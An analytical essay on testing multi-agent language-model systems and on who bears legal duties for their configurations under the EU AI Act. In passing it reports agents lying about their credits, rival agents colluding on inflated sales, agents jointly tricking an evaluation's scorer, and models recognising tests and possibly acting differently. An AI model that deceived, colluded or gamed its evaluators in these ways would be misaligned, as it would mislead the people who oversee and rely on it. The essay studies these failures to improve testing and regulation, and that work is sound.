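Two configurations with the same failure rate can be safe for different reasons. In Abdullah X's experiment, a detailed written rule and a software guard that tracked each file's original restrictions both ended with no forbidden transfers in 384 runs. The agents never attempted one under the written rule, but under the guard they tried in 51 runs and the software stopped them. An operator who recorded only completed transfers would not know that the second configuration was safe only because the guard blocked those attempts.

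Agents can also do well on one safety measure and badly on another. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with more than 120 tools, scarce computing credits and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. In the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, nobody stole, hit anyone or set a fire. But that town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases. Typically, an agent claimed to have no credits left when the ledger showed that it had some.

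A language model reading the logs was not enough to find those cases. In a town with mixed models, an automated classifier flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but only 12 were confirmed when checked against the records. Some of the false alarms were accurate reports of thefts. An operator that uses a model to grade its test runs should therefore check a sample of the grades against account balances or order histories.

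### Certification with failure budgets

Chen turns testing into a procedure for approving rules. The deployer first measures the context, meaning how resources are distributed and how much the group must contribute. It then sets two failure budgets, which cap how often the group may collapse and how often it may sacrifice an agent even though the others could have met the target. The deployer tests each candidate rule in trials with the models it will deploy and rejects the rule if either rate exceeds its budget. A rule that passes gets a provisional certificate that covers only that context and those models.

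The certificate comes with a written safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It sets out the hazard, the evidence and the "defeaters", which are developments that would undermine the argument, such as hidden communication between agents or a gap between the trial environment and the real one. The operator also has monitoring duties. On the purchasing platform, it would track how many firms run out of budget and raise an alarm if losses kept falling on the same kind of firm. If the model, prompt, rules or orchestration (how the software coordinates the agents) change, the configuration goes back for new trials.

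Chen's scheme is sensible but incomplete. It leaves the size of the budgets to the deployer. It rejects rules with too high a risk of long-run drift but has no step for estimating that risk. It also compares estimated failure rates with the budgets, which is lenient when there are few trials. Chen ran about six games per context and rule, and six games without a collapse are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collapse rate as high as 39%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the deployer needs about 300 games without a collapse. A deployer that picks the best of several rules should also test that rule again, because the best score in a comparison is partly luck.

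### What 120 combinations cost

Suppose the operator wants to test five payoff scales, four framings, three personas and two pairs of models. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, or cells. Suppose also that cooperation is near 50%, and that the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two cells, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula gives the number of runs per cell:

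(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. In total, the operator needs about 47,000 runs. If a run covers 12 monthly orders by two agents, that is over 1.1 million model calls. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

For a short game on cheap models, 47,000 runs are feasible, since Chen ran 33,924 games. But if the operator compares 119 cells with the planned configuration at the 5% level, about six will look different by chance. The simplest correction for this raises the requirement to roughly 950 runs per cell.

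The operator can avoid most of these runs by comparing only the average effect of two payoff scales. It can then pool the 24 cells at each scale, so 17 runs per cell are enough, or about 2,000 in total. But averages hide opposite effects. If a larger scale raised cooperation by 20 points in one model pair and lowered it by 20 in the other, the average would show no change.

A screening design further reduces the number of runs by testing only two settings of each factor, usually the extremes. Four factors then make 16 combinations, and a suitably chosen eight of them are enough to estimate each factor's average effect. At 98 runs per combination, the total is 784. But this design can't distinguish a joint effect of payoff scale and framing, for instance, from a joint effect of persona and model pair. It would also miss a problem that arises only at intermediate payoff scales. Screening is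 best for finding which factors need a full test, and a configuration that passes the screen still needs its own trials.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times and relied on patterns across more than 50,000 decisions. That suits a general comparison of mechanisms, but a deployer who needs to know about a single combination should devote most of its runs to it.

### Looking for the worst case

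Repeating a normal month is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the platform fails badly in one run out of 1,000, 390 runs have only about a one-in-three chance of including such a failure. Reid and colleagues instead recommend stress tests, in which the tester deliberately worsens conditions through contradictory goals, missing information, broken tools, scarce resources, or a malfunctioning agent.

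On the purchasing platform, the operator could halve the supply of sensors, turn off stockpiling detection, and add one agent instructed to exploit the others. It could also tell the agents that this month is their last, which removes the threat of retaliation. If the agents still order modestly under all these conditions, that is better evidence than another thousand months of normal operation.

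Stress tests do not show how often a failure will occur, because the tester chooses the conditions. Finding no failures is also reassuring only to the extent that the tester searched hard for them. The two kinds of test therefore serve different purposes, and an operator with a fixed budget has to divide its runs between them.

### Do games predict what happens in a business?

Almost all the numbers in such a protocol will come from simulations, and games are the easiest simulations to run. There is little direct evidence that behaviour in games carries over to real work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) notes that earlier work on game benchmarks had not tested whether the results predicted performance in realistic collaborative tasks, and reports that they do for scientific workflows. This is encouraging, but agents in a research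 team share an assignment, so the result may not hold for agents that work for rival firms.

A game also can't reveal a failure that requires actions its designer left out. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade for 90 days and can negotiate any deals they like. When their target was revenue, some pairs of rival firms began selling goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the sales. One agent proposed the scheme and the other accepted. A pricing game with only two actions would have missed this, as would a test that paired the wrong models.

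*Business Arena* (2026) gives good reasons not to start by testing in a live business, although that would be even more realistic. Losses are irreversible, mistakes can mislead customers or break regulations, and market conditions never repeat, so the tester can't compare two runs fairly. *Business Arena* instead simulates a seller's business with more than 60 tools, using products, prices and delivery times from real Alibaba.com listings. It also warns that any simulator may let an agent score well by exploiting shortcuts.

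*Emergence World* shows both the value and the drawbacks of realistic testing. Akkil and colleagues compared five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources. All ten agents survived in the Claude town, while all ten in the Grok 4.1 Fast town died within four days, after a wave of violence and arson. In the mixed town, three agents survived, and the models behaved differently than they had in single-model towns. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town, and Gemini 3 Flash agents did so in 4.2%, compared with 5.3%.

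Akkil and colleagues conclude that certifiers should test models in representative mixtures. The evidence supports this as a precaution but doesn't establish how much the presence of other models changes an agent's behavior. The figures come from one representative run per town, and the Grok town collapsed so early that its rate covers a much shorter and more desperate period. Within the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations and the third committed only three, so a single rate for Gemini describes none of them well. Akkil and colleagues, who work for the company that built the platform, describe the results as illustrations, not causal claims. A deployer can run a short game 390 times in an afternoon but a 15-day simulation perhaps only a handful of times, so more realistic tests give less reliable estimates of how often something happens.

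Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the factor is 5, the deployer plans for 10%. The factor should be larger when the deployer has less confidence in the simulation, but the method doesn't specify how much larger. It also produces a misleadingly reassuring estimate of zero when no simulated runs fail. It would be safer to multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the data. After 390 runs without a failure, that rate is about 0.8%, which a factor of 5 raises to 4%.

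They also recommend increasing exposure in stages, from simplified simulations to a sandbox with realistic constraints, then a limited pilot, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If the results of two stages conflict, the deployer should find out why before going further. Pilot results can also be biased, because the extra human supervision can hide coordination problems that appear when supervision is reduced.

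### When agents recognise the test

A test is also a poor guide if agents behave differently because they know it is a test, and many models can tell. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

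That measures what models can do when asked, not whether they consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or whether doing so changes their behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activity that suggest they thought they were being tested in about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test about destructive actions, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Models' written remarks about being tested are a less reliable sign. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks very rare in its tests but treats their frequency as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

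The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have prompted both suspicion and caution. Overall, *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. One model suspected that the right answer was to refuse to pour a liquid, but poured it after deciding that the test probably required it to.

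Other evidence on how test awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the effects of manipulating test awareness in earlier experiments varied between models in both size and direction. A deployer therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model will always behave somewhat worse in deployment than in tests.

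Stylised games are probably among the easiest tests for a model to recognise, since few customers give an agent a payoff table and two lettered options. Unlike most researchers, the operator of the purchasing platform can get real transcripts from a pilot. It can mix these with transcripts from its simulation and ask the model to sort them, then remove whatever reveals the simulation and check whether orders change. Both sets should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript strongly affected how much it looked like a test. They recommend reporting recognition scores alongside safety results.

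A test's scoring rule is itself a payoff, so agents may also respond to it. In a case that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, agents in an evaluation worked together to learn how its scorer operated and to trick it. The operator should keep the scorer out of the agents' reach and judge runs partly by measures that the agents cannot influence.

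### Behaviour that changes over a long run

A configuration that passes testing on its first day may behave differently after three months, even if nobody edits it. Agents accumulate memories, messages and conflicts with one another, and each decision depends on that history. In *Emergence World*, the towns differed visibly within the first week, and their outcomes were largely settled by then. If that pattern holds generally, a week of close monitoring would give useful warning, but five towns are too few to show that it does.

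*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated. These figures are projections from a simulation framework, not observations of deployed systems, so operators can't use them to decide how often to retest.

The purchasing platform could instead measure drift directly by rerunning a fixed set of test months every week. If the agents start each test with empty memories, the platform will detect a change in the underlying model, such as an unannounced update by the provider, but not distrust that the agents have learned, because the test erases the experience they learned it from. To detect that distrust, the operator also has to copy the agents' current memories into the test.

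## Legal duties for those who set prompts, payoffs and rules

Tests like these cost money, and often nobody would notice if a platform operator skipped them. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who must test agents, keep records and report failures. One candidate is whoever writes the configuration. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A deployer's choice of prompts, payoffs and rules changes what groups of agents do.
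2. Those choices exist as text and code, so an inspector can read them.
3. The deployer can change them, often within minutes.

A duty of care seems reasonable for anyone who can influence a harm, see how it arises and do something about it. On this argument, legal duties should attach to the configuration as well as to the model.

### How well the premises hold

There is plenty of evidence that configuration changes outcomes, but sometimes in a surprising direction. In Abdullah X's experiment with confidential files, planning agents made forbidden transfers in 12% of runs without a rule, 7% with a brief rule and none with a detailed one. But when the prompt also stated the file's original permission, violations occurred in 7 of 384 runs. Though that number is small, few deployers would have expected a more complete prompt to do any harm. It would have been just as hard to foresee that the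 ban on collusion would make pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents collude more.

It would be unfair to penalise a deployer for a result that nobody could have predicted, but that doesn't weaken the case for a duty to test, because the purpose of testing is to find effects that can't be predicted. Cost is a better objection to the duty, since no law can reasonably demand 47,000 runs from a small firm each time it edits a prompt.

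The deployer's files also contain only part of what an agent reads. By the time a purchasing agent places an order, its context may include a customer's request, a supplier's web page and messages from another firm's agent. Even a supervising agent in the same system has an incomplete view. According to Rauba and colleagues, this is because each agent's context holds material that the supervisor has not read, its weights are hard to interpret, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. A copy of the system prompt is needed to explain a decision, but it is often not enough.

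Prompts may be trade secrets, but a firm can keep records of them without publishing them. It could give the platform or a regulator a hash of each version, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is edited. The firm would then have to show the text only in a dispute, and could use the hash to prove that it had not altered the text since submitting the hash.

The third premise holds only for what the deployer wrote. A deployer cannot rewrite another firm's prompt, and a customer of an off-the-shelf agent may be able to choose only among the options the vendor offers. Some settings also have little effect, such as the risk of a shared loss in the experiment by Huynh and colleagues.

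The argument therefore supports a fairly modest duty on whoever sets part of a configuration to be able to show what they set and to test the changes most likely to matter. It does not justify holding one deployer responsible for everything its agents do in combination with other people's agents.

### Developer, deployer, marketplace or court

Some would rather regulate the model's developer. Models can behave very differently under identical conditions, as Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast did in GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemma stories. There are few developers, they know their models best, and an improvement in training reaches every customer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, follows this approach. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but places no such duty on a firm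 that only rents a model and writes prompts for it. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The weakness of this position is that the gap between Claude and Grok disappeared when both were given only a payoff table. A developer cannot vouch for behaviour in configurations it will never see. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that companies selling API access to general-purpose systems may find it difficult, if not impossible, to monitor all downstream uses.

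A deployer knows what its agents are for and chooses the rules they work under. Changing only the rule about who bears a loss greatly changed how many of Chen's agents survived, which is good evidence for regulating configurations. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) also addresses organisations that deploy agents, though as voluntary guidance. But a deployer controls only its own side of an interaction. One uncooperative model can end mutual cooperation in every pairing it joins, and its partners' deployers cannot prevent this by improving their own records.

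Regulating the shared environment would place legal requirements on marketplaces and on the protocols agents use to deal with each other. A marketplace operator sees every agent's orders and can enforce limits that work on any model. In the Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforced sanctions reduced collusion far more than a written ban did. Such sanctions require reliable agent identities, because otherwise a firm could escape a suspension by registering a new agent the next day.

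But an operator may not want to stop the harm. In the two-supplier example, sales come to $720 a day when both charge $8 and $700 when both charge $7, so a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales earns slightly more from collusion. Its software can also miss misconduct that it doesn't measure, and agents that deal with each other by email have no marketplace operator.

The last option is existing liability law. Courts can order compensation without anyone having to list dangerous uses or inspect harmless configurations. The theory that Rauba and colleagues apply to agents also supports this option. An employer cannot always see how hard an employee works, so economists suggest paying the employee by results. A regulator similarly cannot easily see how carefully a firm tests, but liability makes the firm pay for bad results.

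The difficulty is proving that a prompt caused the harm. Suppose a new clause raises the share of months with stockpiling from 10% to 30%, and never prevents stockpiling that would otherwise have happened. The chance that the clause caused any one month's stockpiling is 20/30, or 67%, so a court that asks whether the clause more likely than not caused the harm would find for the claimant. If the share rises only to 18%, the chance is 8/18, or 44%, and every claim would fail even though the clause made stockpiling nearly twice as frequent. The claimant also needs the old and new prompts to estimate these rates, which the defendant may not have kept.

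On this evidence, legal duties are best applied first to shared environments that have an operator able to enforce the rules. Elsewhere, a duty to keep configuration records would make liability much more workable. Developers would still need rules of their own, because a deployer cannot retrain a model whose behaviour does not change with the stakes.

### What the EU AI Act covers, and from when

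The EU AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that configures and runs agents may be either or both.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the Act's rules for both apply. The Act has no separate category for agents. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also take autonomous capabilities and use in agents into account when they manage those risks. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

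The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force. These are the main dates for agents:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Transparency, for agents that interact with people or generate content | 2 August 2026, for the most part |
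| High-risk systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. The final version includes specific wording on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). But transparency rules have little bearing on two agents that exchange orders no human reads.

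Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III covers eight high-risk areas, which Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Ordinary purchasing and pricing agents fit none of these, so the high-risk rules will usually not require deployers to test them or keep logs, even if the agents behave badly together.

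The way a provider describes a general-purpose agent can bring it under the high-risk rules. Classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as suitable for almost anything is high-risk unless its materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude those uses if the advertising promotes them. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

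For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The provider must also supply instructions for use that describe the system's limits and any changes planned in advance. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

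The instructions could serve much of the purpose of a configuration duty. A vendor that had tested a purchasing agent only with penalties of 5 to 10 points and against two other models could state those limits in the instructions. A customer who set the penalty at 3 would then be using the agent outside its instructions. Human oversight is less promising for joint failures. In the example by Reid and colleagues, someone who watched only the retailer's stock agent would have seen a series of $9,999 orders that each complied with the rules.

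### Can a new prompt be a "substantial modification"?

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a fresh assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

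This definition does not exclude prompts or payoffs. Schnurr lists "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may alter a system's risks, along with new tools, altered filters and changes to human oversight. His closest example to a payoff table is a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Its personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The risks may shift even though no code or training data has changed. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification and asks the Commission for guidance.

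A prompt can also make a system high-risk. If a company connects to a general-purpose system and writes a prompt template for ranking CVs, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The case is less clear if personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

The experiments suggest that "new capabilities" would be a poor criterion. In the hospital pilot by Greiche and colleagues, changing only the prompt's form reversed GPT-5.6 Terra's choice without giving the model any new ability. Schnurr's other criteria fit better because they cover significant changes in the system's performance, bias or robustness. But a deployer has to run tests to detect such changes, so it must do much of the work before it knows whether the law requires it.

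Providers can avoid some new assessments by planning for changes. If a vendor's initial assessment covers penalties from 5 to 20 points, a customer can change the penalty within that range without triggering another one. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, since a broad assessment takes them more work at the start but saves their customers work later. The assessment is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If a vendor tests only penalties of 5 and 20 points, it knows little about how the agents behave at 12.

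Schnurr also warns that a broad reading of "substantial" would discourage firms from improving their systems, and he recommends exempting routine updates. The views are his own, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, and such companies would gain from a narrow reading. His concern is still sound, because a firm that needed a new assessment for every edit might leave a bad prompt in place.

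Small edits can add up, however. If ten successive edits each raise the failure rate by one percentage point, none of them looks substantial, but together they add ten points. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a major one. Chen's much stricter certification scheme requires new trials after every edit.

An agent's behaviour may also change when nobody has edited anything. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This seems right when the drift cannot be traced at all, because the provider could not show that the system had stayed within the limits the provider had assessed. The paper advises providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems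 and affected people. An operator that saves its agents' memories and reruns fixed tests can trace at least some of the drift.

A transitional rule also exempts high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. A firm could lose the exemption by redesigning its agents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission's May draft still gives the original cut-off, 2 August 2026, so anyone relying on the exemption should check the amended Act.

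### When the change is in someone else's system

Schnurr describes a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth allocates beds based partly on the third system's output. The first vendor then recalibrates its risk model on newer data, as planned, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients.

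That update is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and alarm systems now receive scores that mean something slightly different, and may operate outside the range their vendors validated. The alarms could become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), they treat several systems as one if they are part of a more complex system and each one's output influences decisions. This would cover agents that feed data to a decision-making system, so a deployer can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a recruitment tool into five agents. However, the rule determines only whether the combination is high-risk, not which vendor must act when one part changes. Two rival firms' agents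 that meet in a market also hardly form a single system.

The Act also does little to keep these companies informed. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. If the customer becomes a provider, the original provider must normally supply information and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what help they will give, with no similar exemption. It is unclear which provision prevails when a vendor prohibits high-risk modification but its agent becomes part of a high-risk system anyway.

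The Act covers interaction between AI systems in one place. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and, where relevant, this must include analysing how they interact with other AI systems. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could clarify who has to cooperate with whom.

### A penalty clause and a joint loss

Suppose firms A and B each run an agent in the purchasing game. Each firm penalizes its agent for stockpiling by deducting points from the agent's budget, 5 at A and 3 at B. A's agent does best by ordering modestly, no matter what B's agent does. B's agent does best by doing what it expects A's agent to do, so it orders modestly too, and each firm loses 2 points a month.

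A then rewrites its clause and cuts the penalty to 3, so that its agent can react faster to shortages. It tests the new prompt against a partner that orders modestly. Its agent still orders modestly, because it loses 2 points that way and would lose 3 by stockpiling, so A approves the change. But ordering modestly is now the best choice for each agent only if it thinks the other will do so more than half the time. After a late delivery, each expects the other to stockpile. Both double their orders, and each firm loses 6 points a month instead of 2, not counting the penalties, which are internal to each firm. Neither agent has broken a rule, and B has changed nothing.

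Buying sensors is not a high-risk use, so the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply. To see what difference they would make, suppose that A and B are care homes that share a pool of temporary staff. They use agents from the same vendor to assign shifts partly according to workers' past conduct, which falls under employment in Annex III. Stockpiling now means reserving more workers than a home needs. After 2 December 2027, the duties would be as follows:

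| | Sensors | Care staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Nobody | The vendor before sale; A only if its edit is a substantial modification |
| **Record** | Nobody | The vendor must build in logging; A and B must each keep the logs they control |
| **Report the edit** | Nobody | Apparently nobody, unless the vendor's instructions or a contract require it |
| **Report the loss** | Nobody | A and B, if it is a serious incident; the vendor must then report it too |

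Whether A had to test its edit depends on the vendor's original assessment. If that assessment covered penalties as low as 3, A had no duty to obtain a new one. If it covered penalties only down to 5, the edit was unplanned, but A would need a new assessment only if the edit also affected compliance with the Act's requirements. A could cite its own test, in which nothing changed, as evidence that it did not.

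That test was too narrow because it included only a cooperative partner. A trial with a suspicious partner would have exposed the problem. The vendor was better placed to run that trial, since it supplied both agents and had to consider their interaction in its monitoring. But monitoring after sale could easily come too late, and the vendor may not have known about A's edit.

The two homes may not have to report the loss either. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, including death, serious harm to health, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. An unstaffed night shift on which a resident is seriously injured could qualify, but extra agency fees probably would not, even if they ruined one of the homes.

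B could still sue A or rely on any contract between them. B would need A's old and new clauses, the exact model version and both agents' logs to show that the edit made double booking more likely. A could reply that B had used a penalty of 3 all along, and that setting it at 5 would have prevented the losses. Both claims are true, so a court would have trouble assigning the loss to either firm alone. An operator of the staff pool could have prevented the losses by capping reservations.

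### Records that would have helped, and what they cost

Four measures would have made the case easier to resolve, and some might have prevented it.

| Measure | Use in the case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned prompts, payoffs and rules | Shows what each agent read before and after the edit | Protecting confidential data in the saved text |
| Change record with reason, approval and tests | Shows that A tested only a cooperative partner | Staff time and slower edits |
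| Notice of changes that affect others | Gives the vendor or pool operator a chance to test the pair | Disclosure of business plans |
| Incident report naming the configuration | Lets others look for the same combination | Legal exposure for the firm that reports |

The operator should save the full text that the agent received, because many systems assemble prompts from templates and retrieved documents just before each call. Storage is cheap, since a million calls of about 5,000 tokens each, or 20 kilobytes of text, fill 20 gigabytes. The saved text may include workers' personal data or a supplier's confidential prices, so the operator also has to restrict access and decide when to delete it.

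Change records take more work. If each takes 15 minutes and a team makes 20 edits a week, the paperwork takes five hours a week. Properly comparing the system before and after one edit takes 780 runs, 390 for each version. With two agents and 12 monthly orders per run, that is 18,720 model calls, or about 374,000 a week for 20 edits. Most firms would do better to combine edits into one weekly release and test that, although they would not know which edit caused a problem. Even a change of format can alter the results, so exempting edits that look trivial would be risky, though it would save more work. A small set of standard tests after every release is a reasonable minimum.

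Firms should sometimes notify the platform operator instead of one another. If two competing sellers told each other how their pricing agents weigh long-run profit, collusion would be easier, and the exchange might create the evidence of an agreement that competition authorities otherwise lack. Notifying the operator avoids most of this danger. The operator could privately test the new configuration against the others and tell the affected firms only whether the combination passed.

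An incident report should give the version of every model, prompt, payoff and rule involved, identify the other agents, and list any actions that agents attempted but software blocked. A report that reads only "the agent over-ordered" would not help another care home find out whether it has the same problem. But a firm that names the clause it rewrote gives claimants their best evidence, so firms have an incentive to write vague reports or none. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by keeping reports confidential or barring their use in civil claims, while still allowing claimants to obtain the underlying logs.
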